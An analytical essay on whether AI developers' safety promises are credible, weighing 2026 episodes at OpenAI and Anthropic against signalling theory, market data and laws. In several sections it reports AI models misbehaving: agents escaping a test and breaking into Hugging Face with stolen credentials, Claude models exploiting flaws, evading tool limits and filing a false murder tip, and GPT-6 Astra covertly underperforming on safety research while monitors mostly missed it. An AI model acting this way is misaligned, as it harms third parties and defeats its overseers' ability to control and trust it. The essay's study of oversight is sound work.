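In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Outsiders could not check this. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the amount was fixed and would not grow with OpenAI's supply. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, that amount would have been about 2% of the total by 2025.

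The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Lazzaro cites a colleague's report that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

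OpenAI lost Leike to Anthropic. A year later, far more engineers were moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, though safety was only one possible reason. Investors don't seem to have minded, as OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion early in 2024 to $157 billion that October. No regulator seems to have acted over the promise.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy requires the company to take stronger precautions the more dangerous its models could be, and the original version committed it to pause training if its safeguards didn't keep up with the risk.

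Anthropic has since weakened the policy at least twice. In May 2025, it narrowed a security standard about a week before applying it to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, noticed the change and objected that a company shouldn't weaken a standard just before it has to meet it.

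The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, went much further. In an exchange reprinted by Mowshowitz, Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who criticised Anthropic's draft bill, complains that the new version abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risks are under control. Calvin also objects to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which he says has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei defended both documents as giving the company necessary flexibility. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

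Anthropic published these changes, so in the terms of the reputational bond the chance of detection was close to 100%. But audiences may punish a developer less for withdrawing a promise than for breaking one. That is a serious weakness in a promise to pause, which requires nothing of a developer until the day it has to pause. If the developer can withdraw the promise shortly before that day and keep its reputation, the promise never constrains it. On the other hand, a developer that openly gives up a promise is more honest than one that leaves it on its website and ignores it, and a harsh penalty for revisions would encourage developers to do the latter.

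It is almost impossible to tell what Anthropic lost by withdrawing its best-known safety promise in the 2026 revision, because its dispute with the Pentagon came to a head three days later and many consumers admired its stand. Its reputation for principle may well have risen that week despite the revision.

### A resignation at Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict.

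Two current employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). He said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Amodei answered with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down and for developers to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Huamani (2026) adds in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This finding supports what Coxon said about the pace of the work. It doesn't show that the work was reckless, and it is hard to say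 what evidence would, because Coxon didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular promise.

In response to the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would restrict every developer, including those that had made no safety promises.

Anthropic also lost support in the AI safety field, which had supplied most of its early staff. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent people in the field broke with the company before its shares went on sale. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19, the first day of trading. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan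 that the company remained true to its vision and had tried to get developers to compete on safety.

Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion that day. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by December 4 they stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. These swings are a poor measure of Coxon's effect, because his accusation had been public for ten weeks when the shares went on sale and the offer price already reflected whatever investors made of it.

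### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the incident, and on September 12 Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

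OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The researchers dispute this. Their accounts come from their online posts and from *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety bodies.

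| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing from OpenAI | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and checked with his managers |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, asked the IT staff to end it, and reported her mistake within minutes |

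NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said all three fired employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside evaluators. But Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no details of the violations.

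Outsiders can't tell who is right, because a company might withhold the details of an alleged leak either to conceal that it was punishing critics or to avoid spreading the leaked information further. The order of events looks bad for OpenAI, but people who investigate a major incident also handle more secrets than most of their colleagues, so they have more chances to break the rules.

There is no sign yet that OpenAI has lost customers over the dismissals. NPR reports that California had sued the company by mid-November, but over the Hugging Face break-in, not the dismissals. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the dismissed researchers feared the company's treatment of them had discouraged their former colleagues from speaking freely.

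### The false murder tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

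The case that attracted the most attention involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had set it to invent tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating it might have information on one of them.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model submitted the form on July 18, and that Anthropic found out on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 of those 81 days to discover the incident, so the main failure was in monitoring its own tests. Anthropic said the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact, but it cut off internet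 access for Claude in all internal testing until it could be confident of catching such behaviour.

Anthropic had been slow to find an earlier incident too. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 records of tests, but it didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August, when it was gathering records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

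Calvin notes that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming these break-ins on a faulty test set-up rather than the model's goals, and later walked this back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

The police website had marked the murder tip as spam, and no officer had looked at it. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the public would probably never have heard of it. The bad press therefore resulted from disclosure, and a developer that cared only about money would weigh such press against the risk of being found out. Suppose (the figures are invented) that disclosing an incident costs a developer $5 million in lost business and that a cover-up would cost $50 million if discovered. On average, the developer saves money by hiding any incident that has less than a 10% chance of being discovered. It saves even more by not looking for incidents, since it then has nothing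 to hide. An audience that wants to hear about accidents should punish a developer much less for reporting one than for concealing it.

Anthropic evidently suffered little commercial damage. The share of American businesses paying for its products still rose in October, according to Ramp's payments data.

### Staff who can quit in public

Customers discovered none of these five shortfalls. Current or former employees were the source of the accusations in three cases, outsiders found another by reading Anthropic's policies, and Anthropic reported the last one itself. Staff are important monitors because they see unpublished tests and know which teams get computing power.

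Mission-driven staff are especially useful monitors. An employee who took the job because the company seemed careful has a reason to leave if it isn't, and may want to explain why. An insincere developer that recruits through safety branding therefore hires people who might expose it.

The number of potential witnesses makes a large difference. Suppose 20 employees know that a developer has skipped a test it promised to run, and each decides independently whether to speak out. The last column of the table shows the most the developer could gain from breaking the promise and still be deterred by the risk to a reputation worth $100 million.

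| Chance that each employee speaks out | Chance that at least one does | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | $88 million |
| 5% | 64% | $64 million |
| 1% | 18% | $18 million |

A secret is hard to keep when enough employees know it, even if they are fairly timid. But their decisions about whether to speak aren't really independent. Something that silences one of them, such as a dismissal, may silence the others too, and outsiders may not believe an employee who does speak.

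Employees who own shares have an obvious reason to stay silent, because a scandal that lowers the price can cost each of them a great deal. Selling shares makes it easier to speak out, because the money can allow an employee to resign. Anthropic's staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, or about $4 million on average.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by this, and OpenAI released former staff from the agreements. But ordinary confidentiality rules still apply throughout the industry. A researcher who resigns can warn the public but usually can't publish the internal documents that support the warning.

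The dismissals at OpenAI give staff another reason to be afraid. Korbak and colleagues write that if behaviour that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone else has to guess where the line is. Even if OpenAI's version of events is true, this could discourage staff from speaking, because they can't see the evidence. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help whether or not OpenAI's version is true. Acting together also gives employees some protection. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace, and it would be hard to dismiss them all.

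Resignations also remove people who could monitor a developer from inside. If the most worried employees leave first, those who remain are less likely to object next time. Coxon could probably tell the public more about Anthropic in September 2026 than he will be able to a year later. A worried employee may do more good by staying, as Hubinger did after publicly agreeing with Coxon. It counts in Anthropic's favour that a senior employee could speak out and stay, although a well-known researcher probably risks less by speaking out than a junior one.

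### Do broken promises count as hypocrisy?

People may judge a developer more harshly for a lapse if it had promised to be careful. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) studied a similar reaction to individuals in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, which reports five experiments in which participants judged people who condemned bad behaviour. Participants took the condemnation as a sign that the speaker behaved well, and found it more convincing than a direct statement such as "I don't do that". When the speaker turned out to have done what they condemned, participants thought worse of them than of someone who had lied about their own conduct.

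Jordan and colleagues argue that people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal. If so, people should not dislike a hypocrite who sends no false signal. Participants did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who condemned something but admitted doing it themselves. Admitting to an unrelated fault didn't help.

These were judgements of imaginary individuals, so they apply only loosely to companies, but they suggest that Anthropic is unusually exposed if it falls short of its safety claims. According to Nolan, its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, so founding the company amounted to condemning a rival. By Jordan and colleagues' reasoning, that should have impressed the public more than Anthropic's statements about its own care, and it should make a lapse look worse.

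Anthropic is also something of an honest hypocrite, because it says openly that the technology it is building could be catastrophic. A *Saturday Night Live* sketch in September made fun of this by having an actress playing Amodei announce that the heads of the AI companies do not condone what they are doing. This candour may soften the charge that Anthropic is building something it calls dangerous, but it shouldn't excuse the separate fault of breaking a promise about testing.

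Evidence from the car industry suggests that companies can face a similar penalty. *The Liability of Good Reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that car makers with better reputations suffered more in the American market when they had to recall defective cars. But drivers had presumably paid for reliability, whereas few of Anthropic's customers seem to pay extra to prevent catastrophe.

AI developers are hard to compare fairly. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of tests, but OpenAI's incident was more serious, so a harsher reaction to OpenAI wouldn't show that promises don't matter. SpaceXAI has promised less than Anthropic and drawn less anger from the safety community, which looks like a penalty for promising more. But SpaceXAI had few admirers in that community to begin with, and critics may also be concentrating on Anthropic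 because it builds some of the most capable models or because they think it is more likely to listen.

An experiment could settle some of this by giving all participants the story of the false murder tip and varying whether the developer had promised strict testing, made a vague safety claim or said nothing. Participants would then rate the developer and bid for a subscription to its model. If the promise lowered the ratings but not the bids, falling short of it would have hurt the developer's reputation without hurting it commercially.

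A hypocrisy penalty discourages insincere safety promises in particular, because an insincere developer expects to break its promises more often than a sincere one does. But it also gives both kinds of developer a reason to promise less, or to promise something so vague that nobody can show they broke it. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause would be a natural response to such a penalty, whatever the company's actual reasons were.

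### Lost esteem and lost money

All five episodes damaged somebody's opinion of a developer, but both companies kept growing. Demand for AI was rising so fast that a developer could have lost a good deal of business and still grown, so this growth doesn't show that the penalty for falling short is close to zero. The table shows how much a developer's sales would change if a scandal cost it a tenth or three-tenths of the sales it would otherwise have made.

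| Growth in sales without a scandal | With a tenth of sales lost | With three-tenths lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10% | −30% |
| 50% | 35% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 200% | 170% | 110% |

If a market doubles, a developer that loses 30% of the sales it would otherwise have made still grows by 40%. OpenAI's rising valuation in 2024 and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that customers and investors didn't care when the companies fell short of their safety claims.

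Market shares are better evidence, because rising demand doesn't raise everyone's share. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, Anthropic and OpenAI both gained share in 2026, while Google, which had no comparable scandal over its safety claims, lost share. If customers punished Anthropic and OpenAI, the effect was evidently smaller than the effect of having better models.

Market shares would not show a penalty that falls on the whole industry. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a customer who believed him had little reason to switch from one to the other. Some customers may have bought less AI from every developer, which would leave market shares unchanged. Others may have wanted to leave but stayed because they had already built their software around one developer's models.

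The evidence rules out a collapse in sales after any of these episodes, but a loss too small to detect in these figures could still matter to a developer. At Anthropic's revenue rate in about June 2026, a 5% loss of sales, which these figures couldn't reveal, would be more than $2 billion a year.

Developers lost esteem mostly among people who buy little from them, such as safety researchers and campaigners. These people can still harm developers, because some are potential recruits and some advise officials. This harm would take longer to appear than a fall in sales, and no figures have yet been published on Anthropic's hiring since Coxon resigned.

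A company that loses esteem may also change its behavior, even if it loses little money. Amodei called for a slowdown within weeks of Coxon's resignation, and Altman offered evaluators more access after the Hugging Face break-in. But both responses were new safety claims, and outsiders will have to check whether the companies follow through.

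## Which acts still tell sincere developers from insincere ones?

In 2026, developers paused training, published embarrassing results and let outsiders inspect their work, as well as making safety claims. For each act, an outsider can ask whether an insincere developer in the same position would also have done it, given what it would lose and how much its reputation would gain.

Whether an act is evidence of sincerity depends partly on the developer's circumstances. For example, a developer whose model has just broken into another company's servers has selfish reasons to stop training. The relevant returns are those the developer could expect when it acted, which may differ from what it later earned. A loss that the developer can avoid by changing its mind is also weaker evidence of sincerity than one it can't.

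An act rarely settles whether a developer is sincere. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a developer is sincere at 50%. If 60% of sincere developers and 40% of insincere ones would perform some act, seeing it should raise that estimate to 60%. If only 30% of sincere developers and 5% of insincere ones would perform it, the estimate should rise to 86%. Not performing the second, rarer act doesn't show that a developer is insincere, since most sincere developers wouldn't perform it either.

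### Holding back a model

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but released it only in March 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT. CSET treated the delay as an instalment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue it couldn't recover, and compared the delay favourably with OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. Fortune (2024) reports that Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report while sitting on OpenAI's board, says the comparison enraged Sam Altman. If so, Altman evidently valued a reputation for safety.

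Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. That delay overstates what Anthropic knowingly gave up, because few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular, and OpenAI had other advantages besides an earlier launch. But Anthropic could also expect little reputational gain, since hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it. An insincere start-up that needed customers would probably have launched, unless it lacked the computing power to serve them or thought the model wasn't ready.

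The delay is therefore fairly good evidence about Anthropic in 2022, but weaker evidence about the much larger company that now competes for the lead. Anthropic received a lot of publicity when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and selected partners could still use the model, so it probably gave up less, relative to its size, than it did in 2022.

### Slowing down

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). It paused again from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Under the company's new rules, its monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm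 is false.

An insincere developer would probably have paused the training run too, because agents that can escape from a test can damage the developer's own systems. OpenAI also had to placate officials and make repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of workloads stayed on hold until OpenAI could move them to upgraded environments.

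The new monitoring may be better evidence of sincerity than the pauses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development, and OpenAI pays for it as long as the monitoring continues. But a developer that only wanted to get through a bad month could quietly cut the monitoring back later.

A pause doesn't show that a developer is more careful than one that keeps going. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued in August that its guardrails already prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause. If so, Anthropic was right to carry on, but outsiders had no way to check.

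In September, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of AI, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Amodei said that pacing doesn't mean halting training.

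A leading developer gives up very little by calling for a joint slowdown. It keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally, and it loses nothing if nobody does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Anthropic's share filing six weeks later added no sacrifice. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company would not pace the frontier on its own, and its business plan depended on using AI to build better AI.

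An insincere leader could therefore have written the same essay, as could a sincere one that believed slowing down alone would hand the lead to a careless rival, so the essay is almost no evidence of whether the leader is sincere.

Anthropic then slowed down alone, though not by much. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with progress on safety. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment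 and related projects. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If the new model would raise revenue by a fifth (a guess), a six-week delay would cost Anthropic roughly $1.5 billion in sales and create some risk of falling behind.

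Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, and the price had swung widely since the shares went on sale. But if even 1% of the rise was due to the delay, shareholders gained more than the delay cost. Amodei could hardly have counted on that gain. Goodwill in Washington was easier to foresee. Lotz notes that calls for restrictions on AI were growing just as the balance of power there was about to shift.

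The delay may also be smaller than it looks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay doesn't cover the rest of the company's research and development. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. The outside evaluators could settle the question by publishing the original start date and how Anthropic used the reserved computers in November and December.

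The delay is better evidence of sincerity than OpenAI's pauses because no incident forced it. It is still only moderate evidence until someone independent confirms the details.

### Pledges and trustees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They can change their minds, so they give up nothing until they transfer the shares. Keeping the pledge would show generosity, which is different from caring about AI safety. It wouldn't reduce the founders' power either, because Anthropic has created a separate share for them that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. So founders who wanted influence more than wealth could keep the pledge and still race.

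Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, is harder to explain as self-interest. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. Founders who cared only about money or control wouldn't let outsiders choose most of the board unless they expected to be able to overrule them.

However, Anthropic's founders can do so if employees support them. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. It helps protect the founders from outside shareholders, a protection many founders want for selfish reasons. The trust would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if the trustees ever blocked a launch the founders wanted and the founders accepted the decision. No such case seems to be on the public record.

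### Supporting laws that bind the supporter

Supporting a bill commits a developer to nothing until the bill passes, and the law then binds its main rivals too. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would require testing of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research, according to the business blog Digital Applied (2026). That covers Anthropic and a handful of competitors. An insincere leading developer might favour such a law because it would slow its competitors as well as itself.

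Amodei's position on lawsuits is better evidence of sincerity. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that complying with an AI law shouldn't protect a developer from liability for harm, and that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. Anthropic is more exposed to lawsuits than a rival that has published less, because a plaintiff could use Anthropic's hundreds of pages of warnings to show that the company foresaw the harm. An insincere developer in Anthropic's position would probably have asked for protection from lawsuits in return for supporting a law.

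Still, Anthropic gives up little by taking this position while no such bill is close to passing, and its leaked draft would have overridden a good deal of state law. Outsiders will learn more from what its lobbyists ask for once Congress starts negotiating a bill's text.

### Publishing bad news

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model covertly did worse work on some safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that, on matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it presented the work as safety research. An earlier model had shown almost no gap.

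OpenAI can't take this back, and critics, regulators and plaintiffs can cite it as proof that the company's monitoring fails. But few customers use the model for safety research, so OpenAI risked little revenue. It also had a particular reason to look open, because it had dismissed three safety researchers a month earlier.

OpenAI's decision to look for the problem may be better evidence of sincerity than its decision to publish the result. An insincere developer has less reason than a sincere one to pay for a test of whether its model neglects safety work. It still has some reason, because a model that secretly neglects one kind of work might also neglect work that earns money.

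Readers also can't see what a developer leaves out. A developer that finds two bad results and publishes both looks the same as one that finds ten and publishes two. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Letting reviewers in

A developer gives up some choice over what a report says when it lets outsiders write it. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals the company hadn't intended. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training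 methods.

METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An insincere developer would have worked hard to avoid a review like this.

Access of this kind takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, whether the developer is careful or careless. A careless developer also risks a damning report, so giving access is a greater burden for it, as Spence's model requires of a signal. An insincere developer might still invite reviewers if it thought it could limit what they saw, and it would receive some of the credit as soon as it announced the invitation.

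Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, but Anthropic could end its arrangement because it is voluntary. Reviewers who hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to be lenient. METR doesn't seem to have been lenient, which counts in favour of both organisations.

The last column of the table gives rough guesses of how many times more likely a sincere developer is to perform each act than an insincere one in the same position. A ratio of 1 means the act carries no information about sincerity, and a ratio of 3 would raise the estimated probability that a developer is sincere from 50% to 75%. The ratios shouldn't be multiplied together, because a single motive, such as wanting to look good before selling shares, could explain several acts.

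| Act | Main cost | Main offsetting gain | How reversible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delayed release of Claude, 2022–23 | Months of sales and attention | Small at the time | Lost time is gone for good | 2 to 4, for Anthropic as it was then |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | A few weeks of some training | Repairs it needed anyway; calmer officials | Over within weeks | 1 to 1.5 |
| Amodei's call for a joint slowdown | Almost none | Praise, while keeping the lead | Easily | About 1 |
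| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps $1.5 billion | Goodwill in Washington; possibly a higher share price | Lost time is gone, but the delay can end in January | 1.5 to 3 |
| Founders' pledges | None until they give | Admiration | Easily, until they give | 1 to 1.5 |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A majority of the board | Reputation; protection from shareholders | Founders and staff can overrule it | 1.5 to 2.5 |
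| Support for a law that preserves liability | More exposure to lawsuits | Influence over the law | Easily, until it passes | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| OpenAI's report on underperformance | Ammunition for critics and plaintiffs | Credit for candour | Permanent | 1.5 to 3 |
| Anthropic's admission of METR | Risk of a damning report | Some credit in advance | The report is permanent, but access can end | 2 to 5 |

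### Why checks and penalties work differently from gestures

An act that costs sincere and insincere developers the same, such as a $50 million donation to charity, doesn't show which ones are sincere. Suppose instead that a developer pays an auditor $2 million to check its safety claim. The audit raises the chance of exposing a false claim from 5% to 50%, and exposure costs a developer $200 million. A sincere developer pays only the fee, but the audit costs an insincere one $92 million on average, because its expected loss from exposure also rises from $10 million to $100 million.

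In the earlier model, outside checks raise *p* and legal penalties raise *L*, while the sincere developer's cost, *h*, hardly changes. This assumes the checks are accurate. If the auditor wrongly failed one careful developer in 20, the sincere developer's expected cost would rise by $10 million.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argued that published principles weren't enough and that AI developers should make claims precise enough for others to test. Its ten recommendations, all of which depended on goodwill at the time, included third-party audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, a shared record of AI incidents, and more computing power for academics to check companies' claims.

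California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether the developer is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which protects a sincere developer that turns out to be wrong. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, which makes exposure more likely.

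SB 53's weak point is its fine, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. A finding that a developer had lied about safety would presumably hurt it more than the fine, but that means most of the deterrent is still the developer's reputation. The law also doesn't require an outside audit, so the state relies largely on what developers and whistleblowers tell it.

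The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines, including for misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's turnover. For a full year at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, that would be about $2 billion, but the limit is lower for now because Anthropic has grown so fast.

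These laws also help outsiders see which safety claims a developer can be penalized for breaking. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains separate and also covers internal practices that go beyond the law. If OpenAI dropped one of those extra practices, it would probably lose only some reputation. The new framework covers OpenAI's released models, but it covers models used only inside the company in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. That limit matters because the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test.

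Anthropic's share listing created another penalty for false claims, since American shareholders can sue a public company over false statements that affect its share price. If Anthropic had invented the November start date for its next model, people who bought shares because of the announcement could have a serious case. This makes the announcement somewhat more believable than it would have been a month earlier. The law does little about statements like "we take safety seriously", because courts usually consider them too vague to mislead an investor.

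Like the penalty for hypocrisy, legal penalties can make developers promise less. Under SB 53, each developer writes the framework it must follow, so it has a reason to write an undemanding one. Regulators can prevent this only by setting some of the content themselves, as the EU partly does.

### What happens when rivals copy an act

One might object that any act that wins admiration will soon attract imitators and then no longer distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones. The events of 2026 support this. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other companies' leaders had joined the call within two days of Amodei's September essay. According to Karpf, they included Altman and Elon Musk. Before that, Axios noted, all the frontier companies had adopted the word "pacing" and jointly signed a letter about it.

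Amodei's "race to the top" is meant to get other companies to copy responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when someone has joined Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise a practice just to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of what attracts recruits. A useless practice could also spread this way.

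When rivals copy a developer's safety measures, the industry can become safer even as it gets harder to tell which developers are sincere. If rivals announce a delay without actually delaying, the public can no longer use such announcements to judge sincerity, and the industry is no safer.

A costly act is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity from the first developer to try it. That developer doesn't know how audiences will react, whereas those that follow have seen the reward. A second six-week delay, by Anthropic or anyone else, would be weaker evidence than the first, because every developer now knows that a delay needn't frighten investors.

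Outside checks are harder to fake, since an insincere developer can easily announce an audit but may not pass it. But it can get around this by choosing a lenient auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.
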